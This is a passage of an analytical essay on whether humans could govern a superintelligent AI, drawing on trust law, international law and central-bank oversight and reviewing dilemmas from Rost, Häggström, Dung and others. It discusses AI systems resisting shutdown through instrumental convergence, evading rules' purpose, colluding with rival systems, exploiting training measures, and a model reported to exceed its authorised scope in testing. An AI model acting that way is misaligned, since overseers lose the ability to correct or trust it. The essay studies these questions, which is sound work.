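A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, must put the other party's interests first. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court still made him give the child the lease and its profits. Otherwise, the court reasoned, trustees would be tempted to let renewals slip so that they could take the leases themselves. The trustee's duty came from his control over someone else's property, so he would have owed the same duty to a brilliant adult.

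Guardianship depends on the weaker party's own ability. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, others may decide for a person who, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, cannot understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. Any decision they make must be in the person's best interests. A person does not lack capacity merely because they choose unwisely or because someone else would choose better. Capacity is therefore what Rawls calls a range property, which everyone above a threshold has equally, however much their abilities differ.

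The rule against unconscionable dealing comes closest to responding to a gap in ability, but an advantage alone doesn't trigger it, however large. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly couple with limited English had guaranteed the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability was limited to $50,000, but it was unlimited. The bank knew that the company was in trouble and didn't tell them. Australia's High Court set the guarantee aside. In 2013, the same court rejected a similar claim by Harry Kakavas, who had lost $20.5 million playing baccarat at a Melbourne casino. The casino had the better odds, but the court found that Kakavas could judge his own interests and that the casino hadn't knowingly exploited any inability to do so.

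Consumer law uses a party's role as a rough substitute for their ability. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawyer who borrowed money for a purpose unconnected with his profession could count as a consumer, regardless of what he knew about contracts. Rules like this are easy to apply, but they sometimes protect the wrong party. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect the side with the weaker AI agent to get worse outcomes when consumers negotiate with firms. They add that widely available consumer agents could compare prices and bargain on people's behalf. A small shop might need the protection instead if a shopper's agent became much more capable than the one the shop could afford.

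### One rule for unequal states

International law, by contrast, gives very unequal parties the same basic status. The United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the General Assembly. This status depends on being a state, which traditionally requires a population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, but not any particular level of power.

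The United Nations Charter itself makes an exception for powerful countries by giving five of them a veto in the Security Council. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance and never paid compensation. The ruling still established that the United States had broken the law, which a court might not have found under a rule favouring stronger states.

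Weak states sometimes prevail when they have something a stronger one needs. Iceland, which has no army, extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, but accepted the new limits in 1976 after Iceland threatened to close a NATO base. Equal status gave Iceland a recognised government that could make this threat, which carried weight because NATO needed the base.

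### Experts whom non-experts supervise

Central banks and courts have more information and expertise about their work than the legislators and voters who supervise them, but less power. A central bank can't raise an army, and the legislature can rewrite the law that created the bank.

Supervisors use simple measures of success. The Bank of England has a 2% inflation target, and its governor must write a public letter to the government whenever inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. A minister can know that prices have risen by 5% without reproducing the bank's economic models. Legislators can also change the goal. In 2018, New Zealand's parliament told its central bank to support employment as well as control inflation, then removed the employment goal in 2023.

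A minister can't fully judge a central bank by its results. UK inflation passed 11% in October 2022, partly because energy prices surged after Russia invaded Ukraine. Economists still disagree about how much of it the Bank of England could have prevented, so a minister who wanted to punish bad judgement would have had trouble telling it from bad luck.

No single figure measures how well a court performs, but judges publish their reasons, and other judges can review them on appeal. Legislatures can also reverse a court's reading of a statute. In 2007, the US Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. Congress had less legal expertise than the justices, but it could understand the outcome, and in 2009 it changed the law to give later workers more time.

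This resembles debate between AI systems, but supervision works better here because there are many independent experts, and critics of the bank or the court can build a career on exposing its mistakes. The legislature would have much less reliable information if all the experts shared an interest in misleading it.

### Duties that depend on an AI system's capability

Some AI developers and governments have made duties depend on how capable a system is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model at the High level needed safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The public version refuses requests for advanced cyberattacks,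 and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision concerned the model's behaviour. Systems on either side of a capability threshold can behave well or badly, so capability alone isn't enough to decide which safeguards a system needs.

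The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The number of operations is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

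Both thresholds compare the system, or the amount of computing used to train it, with a fixed standard rather than with the abilities of the people overseeing it. The duties fall on the developer rather than the AI, much as the law holds a tiger's keeper responsible for what the tiger does. This arrangement makes sense as long as the keeper can control the tiger.

It also matters who decides that a system has crossed the threshold. OpenAI assessed its own model under rules that it can rewrite. It gave the model the highest rating despite a commercial interest in a lower one, which is some evidence of good faith, but a developer under more pressure might not do the same.

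### How far the analogies extend to superintelligence

In almost all of these relations, the stronger party is human, and in some the weaker one is too. Cleaner fish and their clients are the exception, but nobody has shown that the cleaners are much more intelligent than the clients are.

When both parties are human, the weaker one can usually get help from someone about as able as the stronger one. An accountant can audit a trustee on a child's behalf, and a judge who understands both the accountant and the trustee can enforce the result. These institutions depend on the governors and the governed having roughly equal minds, which Tony Rost calls cognitive comparability. A superintelligent trustee might commit breaches that no human accountant would recognise. Even if a court did recognise one, it would need the power to enforce its judgment.

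When humans are the stronger party, how they treat the weaker one depends on their own needs and feelings. People sometimes feel sorry for animals, and they can't build an affordable machine that finds bees' nests as well as a honeyguide does. A superintelligence might feel no pity for humans and have no need of their help. The partnership with honeyguides also probably evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, while people might have only a few years to adapt to a superintelligence.

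Many of the species that humans ignore or cooperate with are safe only because nobody has yet wanted their habitat or their bodies, so counting them doesn't show that stronger parties usually leave weaker ones alone. Perhaps 3 to 5 billion passenger pigeons were alive in the 1800s, and they posed no serious threat to anyone, but hunters and loggers drove them to extinction by 1914. Relations that ended like this are also easy to leave out of such a count, because one of the parties no longer exists.

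The most informative comparisons are between periods when the difference in intelligence stayed the same but something else changed. Cleaner fish scraped at client fish that could no longer swim away, treaties became harsher as the United States grew stronger, and people stopped following honeyguides once they could buy sugar. The same gap in intelligence is therefore compatible with very different treatment of the weaker party. These comparisons cannot show what happens when the gap keeps growing, because it did not grow in any of them.

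## The dilemmas for claims about governing superintelligent systems

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, and that nobody has had to defend this assumption because it has always been true. A superintelligence would make it false. That is a problem for people who claim that humans could govern such a system, but people who claim the opposite face problems of their own, four of which can be set out as dilemmas.

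### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost imagines a superintelligence that holds a limited public office, such as one that checks whether states are keeping a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the office, and have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the case excludes hostile systems. The case also differs from controlling a dangerous machine, because the system has authority over the people who supervise it.

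| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can the people under its authority contest and control its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might repair this |
| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if the system breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might repair this |
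| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The office fails the subsidiarity test because it tends to grow. Legislatures give it more work when they see it doing well, it exceeds its mandate in emergencies and gets approval afterwards, and complex problems have no clear boundaries. Rost thinks independent reviewers who enforce written limits might limit this growth. The resilience failure comes from relying on a single system, and using several systems that check one another might fix it.

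Rost may be too optimistic about written limits. Reviewers have to judge whether the system has exceeded its mandate, but Rost expects humans to lose the ability to evaluate its conduct. Reviewers also need a way to make the system obey, so the limits won't constrain it unless technical work makes it corrigible.

The most useful part of Rost's argument is the prediction that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination will fail together under a superintelligent system, because each requires humans who can evaluate the system for themselves. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still question its governor and appoint another. Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, an abuse gets past all three 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same overseers' understanding, they may fail together, and the abuse then gets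 through 20% of the time.

A critic could object that Rost built the result into the tests by asking whether humans can understand a system they can't, by definition, understand. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them. People who accept Rost's argument can therefore either refuse to let such a system govern or demand less of those who govern them.

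### Public reason and non-domination

The argument about legitimacy starts from John Rawls's view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Those who use this power must therefore give reasons that citizens can assess, a practice Rawls called public reason.

Secrecy can defeat public reason even when there is no gap in intelligence. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, although its developer treated the method as a trade secret. Publishing the method would have removed that obstacle. Rost is more concerned about reasoning that people could inspect in full and still not follow. Rost thinks a system that limited itself to reasoning humans can follow would lose the advantage that qualified it for office.

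But a system can reach a decision one way and defend it another, just as a mathematician can hit on a proof by intuition and still write it out for others to check. The system still could not defend some decisions this way, such as those that rest on a long-range forecast nobody else can check. Under public reason, it could make only the decisions it could defend in terms people can assess, and people would lose any benefits the others would have brought.

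The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you arbitrarily. By this standard, an enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence would likewise dominate humans if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Reformers can rewrite a human institution's mandate and replace its officials, but Rost argues that such reforms do not address domination that comes from the capability gap itself.

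Pettit's definition of domination concerns power, which a capability gap often brings but doesn't guarantee. Under his theory, a system that has uncontrolled power over humans clearly dominates them. Rost wants new theory to explain what contesting such a system's decisions could mean. But a new definition wouldn't give humans any more control, and people who think Pettit's theory is already right about such systems have no reason to want one.

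Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose a smaller change. They ask how people with different political views should reweight their existing aims if superintelligence is on the way. Someone might, for example, give economic equality a different weight in the new circumstances. They argue that preventing catastrophic failures of global coordination would matter more, whatever people's politics. This approach keeps the same principles and changes their weights, but it can't settle Rost's two hard cases. Giving more weight to understanding decisions wouldn't help citizens understand the ones they can't follow.

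### Whether track records or rival systems escape the problem

Joseph Raz's account of authority requires less of citizens than Rawls's. According to Rost, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them. A hiker who wants to avoid storms can sensibly obey a forecaster without knowing any meteorology, as long as the forecasts keep coming true.

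Rost sees two problems with track records as the capability gap grows. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it can foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it. These problems are less serious for frequent decisions with quick, visible results. If a system makes 1,000 such decisions without an error, people can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, provided that later decisions resemble the earlier ones. But a system that behaved well only until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile would have the same record until then.

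Raz's view can therefore justify relying on a superintelligence for routine decisions, but not for rare and irreversible ones. It also doesn't address domination, since an authority that has never made a mistake may still have uncontrolled power.

Rost's case involves a single system, and Rost accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another. These rivals would be roughly equal to one another in mental ability, but not to humans. As in debate, humans would benefit only if the rivals had more to gain from exposing one another than from cooperating at humans' expense. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating.

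Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* applies Aristotle's classification of governments to this question. Inoue expects competing superintelligences to resemble an oligarchy that rules for its own benefit, but is more hopeful about a network in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another. A collapse of the network would threaten the AI systems' goals, so they would have reason to keep it stable. But this protects people only if the AI systems need them in the network.

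### The prediction dilemma

People who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous and people who expect it to be safe are both predicting its conduct. The dilemma challenges the basis for their predictions:

1. Either the principles that apply to humans also apply to a superintelligence, or they don't.
2. If they don't, nobody has grounds for predicting that it would harm humans or that it would help them.
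3. If they do, the capability gap alone doesn't show that humans can't govern it.
4. So people who say that human principles don't apply must give up their predictions, and people who say that they do apply need some reason besides the gap to call a superintelligence ungovernable.

These steps are all a reconstruction, but much of the public debate depends on the kind of prediction they challenge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk and traced each conflict to its roots. On average, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26% and values 11%. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve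 gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The figure for values may be too low, because the guests often left their values unstated and the models had to infer them.

The best reply to the dilemma is that its first premise treats strategic and moral principles as one thing. A superintelligence might follow strategic principles while ignoring moral ones, and predictions of danger usually assume this. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to win at Go and one whose goal is to cure malaria will both fail if someone switches them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to gaining resources and improving their own abilities. This gives a prediction about the kind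 of thing a superintelligence would do, even if, as Vinge's principle implies, nobody could predict its exact moves. Some hopeful predictions, such as that it would trade with humans, also rely on strategic principles.

The reply does not refute premise 3. The same strategic principle protects a player who can toss a coin in private but gives the worst result to a player whose moves the opponent can foresee. Someone who thinks humans couldn't govern a superintelligence therefore has to argue that humans would be more like the second player, and the size of the capability gap doesn't establish whether they would be.

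If even strategic principles didn't apply to a superintelligence, premise 2 would be true, and nobody could predict its conduct. But the optimists and the pessimists wouldn't be equally justified in doing as they liked, because not knowing how dangerous something is gives us a good reason for caution, unless caution is just as dangerous. For example, someone who has no idea whether a bridge will hold has a good reason to stay off it if staying put is safer.

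### Whether an intelligent system would keep a harmful goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar inconsistency in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They state the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

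The second premise, about goals, is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first premise, about control, concerns *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

They then try using the same kind of intelligence in both premises. If it is general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and sometimes change them, so a system that exceeded humans in every domain should be able to do the same. If it is instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things beyond the board and realise, for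 instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would usually keep them, because it would have only its current goal by which to judge the alternatives. A system that wants paperclips would almost never switch to the goal of protecting ecosystems, because switching would almost never get it more paperclips. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the system changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The system would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

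Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "useful for achieving my goal", a system whose only goal is to win at Go will correctly reject the claim that other things are more important.

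This reply assumes that no goal is objectively better than another, and Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular here. He says that objective morality would reliably change a superintelligence's goals only if three disputed views were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Even then, humans might not be safe. If morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace humans with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

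In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung questions whether moral knowledge would guarantee good behaviour. Many philosophers accept internalism, which in a strong form says that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung points out, is no comfort. Häggström's third condition, that knowing what is right compels an intelligent agent to do it, is stronger but much harder to defend.

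As further evidence, Dung notes that developers can train existing systems to do well by almost any measure they choose, and that some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. He leaves open whether a system could acquire all the abilities of a superintelligence no matter which measure it was trained on. If it couldn't, high intelligence would rule out some goals.

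Häggström and Dung make a good case that a superintelligence *could* have harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to inferring from this possibility that hostile AI is likely. The likelihood depends mostly on how developers build and train the system, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

### The enforcement dilemma

Even a superintelligence with some harmful goals might obey rules. The next dilemma concerns why it would:

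1. A superintelligence obeys a rule either because humans can enforce it or because it is willing to obey.
2. If humans can enforce the rule, the capability gap is modest.
3. If it is willing to obey, enforcement is idle.
4. So enforcement works only when the gap is modest, and is idle when it isn't.

Premises 1 and 2 adapt Rost's discussion of corrigibility, and premise 3 is a reconstruction. Rost points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits it could overcome. It might accept them because it wanted to, or its design might make them impossible to escape. If it could not escape them, it would be less capable than the argument supposed. Rost adds that a system might decide for itself that keeping humans' trust was useful.

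Premise 2 conflates capability with power. The chess engine in Jerusalem was far better than its opponents, but the organisers still made it play without a rook. Humans might similarly enforce a rule against a much more intelligent system if they controlled its access to the world. This becomes harder once the system can write software, hire people and copy itself, because it then has many more ways to evade the rule than a chess engine does.

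Premise 3 overlooks cases in which a system obeys only because of willingness and enforcement combined. Suppose a system would gain 10 units by breaking a rule, and its reluctance to do so counts for 6. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 50, its expected penalty is 5. Reluctance and the expected penalty total 11, so it obeys, although neither would be enough alone. If the system becomes more capable and its chance of being caught falls to 2%, the expected penalty falls to 1, and it breaks the rule. Enforcement therefore affects whether the system obeys, and it weakens gradually as the system becomes more capable.

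Rost's example of the Roman dictator shows this mixture in a human institution. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes such restraint to the dictator's limited advantage in ability, his community's expectations and the likely consequences of refusing to step down. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons for restraint.

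Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hopes to rely on AI systems' willingness. He has often said he knows of hardly any cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His main example is a baby controlling its mother, because evolution has made her unable to ignore its crying. In 2025, he proposed trying to build something like a maternal instinct into AI systems so that they would care about people even after becoming far more intelligent than them.

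Hinton's generalisation has other exceptions, such as legislators supervising experts who know much more than they do, but those gaps are small compared with the one he has in mind. A more serious objection is that a baby doesn't really control its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides what is good for it. A superintelligence with a maternal instinct might keep humans safe while preventing them from making choices it considered foolish. Most mothers also expect their children to grow up and make their own decisions, whereas humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. Developers would also still have to work out how to give a system such an instinct and make it last.

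### The authorship dilemma

Willing obedience also requires rules worth obeying, and somebody has to write them:

1. Either humans write the rules for a superintelligence, or it writes them itself.
2. If humans write them, the rules may not fit, because humans can't foresee everything it could do.
3. If it writes them, they may lack legitimacy, because humans can't properly assess them or help to shape them.
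4. So the rules may be either unfit or illegitimate.

Premise 3 comes from Rost's use of Rawls and of Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law comes from deliberation among free and equal citizens. Premises 1 and 2 are a reconstruction, though Rost supports premise 2 by pointing out that a superintelligence might be the only one able to judge whether a measure of success captured what people cared about.

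Trivedi and colleagues give another reason to doubt rules that one side writes alone: the other side will adapt to them. They call AI development "solipsistic" when developers train a system as though the rest of the world won't respond to it. Developers then treat the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ as fixed, but it depends on the system's own policy once people, institutions and other AI systems respond. In one of their imagined examples, three competing AI booking services, each doing what its developers trained it to do, learn to make phantom restaurant reservations. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

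Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to be cooperative. They use "cooperation" to mean taking part in the process through which a society settles on one stable arrangement rather than another. They want developers to test AI systems against others that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design.

An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would know that people respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues answer that people also respond to predictions about them, but this doesn't always make prediction impossible. If turnout in an election will be 90% minus half the turnout a forecaster announces, a forecast of 60% will come true, because 90 − 30 is 60. Responses are a bigger problem when people are trying to be unpredictable, as the weaker player is in matching pennies.

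They also argue that people would resist rules they had no say in, even rules based on perfect predictions, and that the arrangement would then break down. This is a good reason for today's developers to involve the people their systems affect, but it would matter less to a superintelligence that didn't need people's acceptance.

The best reply to the authorship dilemma is that humans and a superintelligence could divide the work. Legislators rarely draft tax law themselves, but they set its aims, listen to objections, choose between drafts and repeal what doesn't work. Humans could do the same with rules that a superintelligence drafted, and ask a rival system to criticise them. Rost cites research in which publicly deliberated constitutions guided AI behaviour as effectively as expert-designed ones. Those systems weren't superintelligent, but the result is some evidence that public participation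 doesn't have to make rules worse.

If a superintelligence drafts rules and humans approve them, the superintelligence still has an advantage. When humans would approve any of fifty drafts, it can offer only the one that suits it best. This is less of a risk with short rules that people can write and understand themselves, such as "Stop when we tell you to", but it is difficult to get the system to follow them.

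### The narrowing dilemma

The last dilemma concerns whether a superintelligence that accepted the same principles as humans would still be far above them:

1. Humans can govern a superintelligence by common rules only if it shares their principles.
2. An agent that shares humans' principles is not far above them.
3. So humans can govern by common rules only an agent that is not far above them.

This argument is also a reconstruction, and the best reply to it is an example from chess. A novice and a chess engine obey the same rules, and the engine wins every game. The shared rules reveal the full gap between them rather than hiding it, because neither player can win by making an illegal move, so the result depends on how well each plays.

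Premise 2 probably seems plausible because "sharing principles" can also mean understanding them equally well. Two taxpayers obey the same tax code, but the one with the better accountant pays less. A superintelligence could likewise obey the letter of a rule while evading its purpose in ways its authors never imagined. The rules of chess have no such loopholes because they settle which moves are legal in every position, but a moral principle such as "Do not exploit another's ignorance" leaves much more room for interpretation.

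The economist Robin Hanson thinks that shared law could protect humans however large the gap became. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared a future full of vastly more capable robots to a country where someone might retire. Retirees have little work to offer and don't need neighbours who share their values, but they do need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argued that robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that if they used the same law with humans, humans could have a long and prosperous future.

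Hanson's proposal avoids the enforcement dilemma, because robots of similar ability could enforce the law against one another. It wouldn't work if one system were far ahead of all the rest. It also assumes that robots couldn't easily exclude humans from the law's protection, but the United States broke its treaties with Native Americans while settlers' property remained fairly secure. Humans would be safer if their property were so entangled with the robots' property, through loans and shares, that nobody could seize one without damaging the other. Even then, humans would have to keep enough property for the damage to matter.
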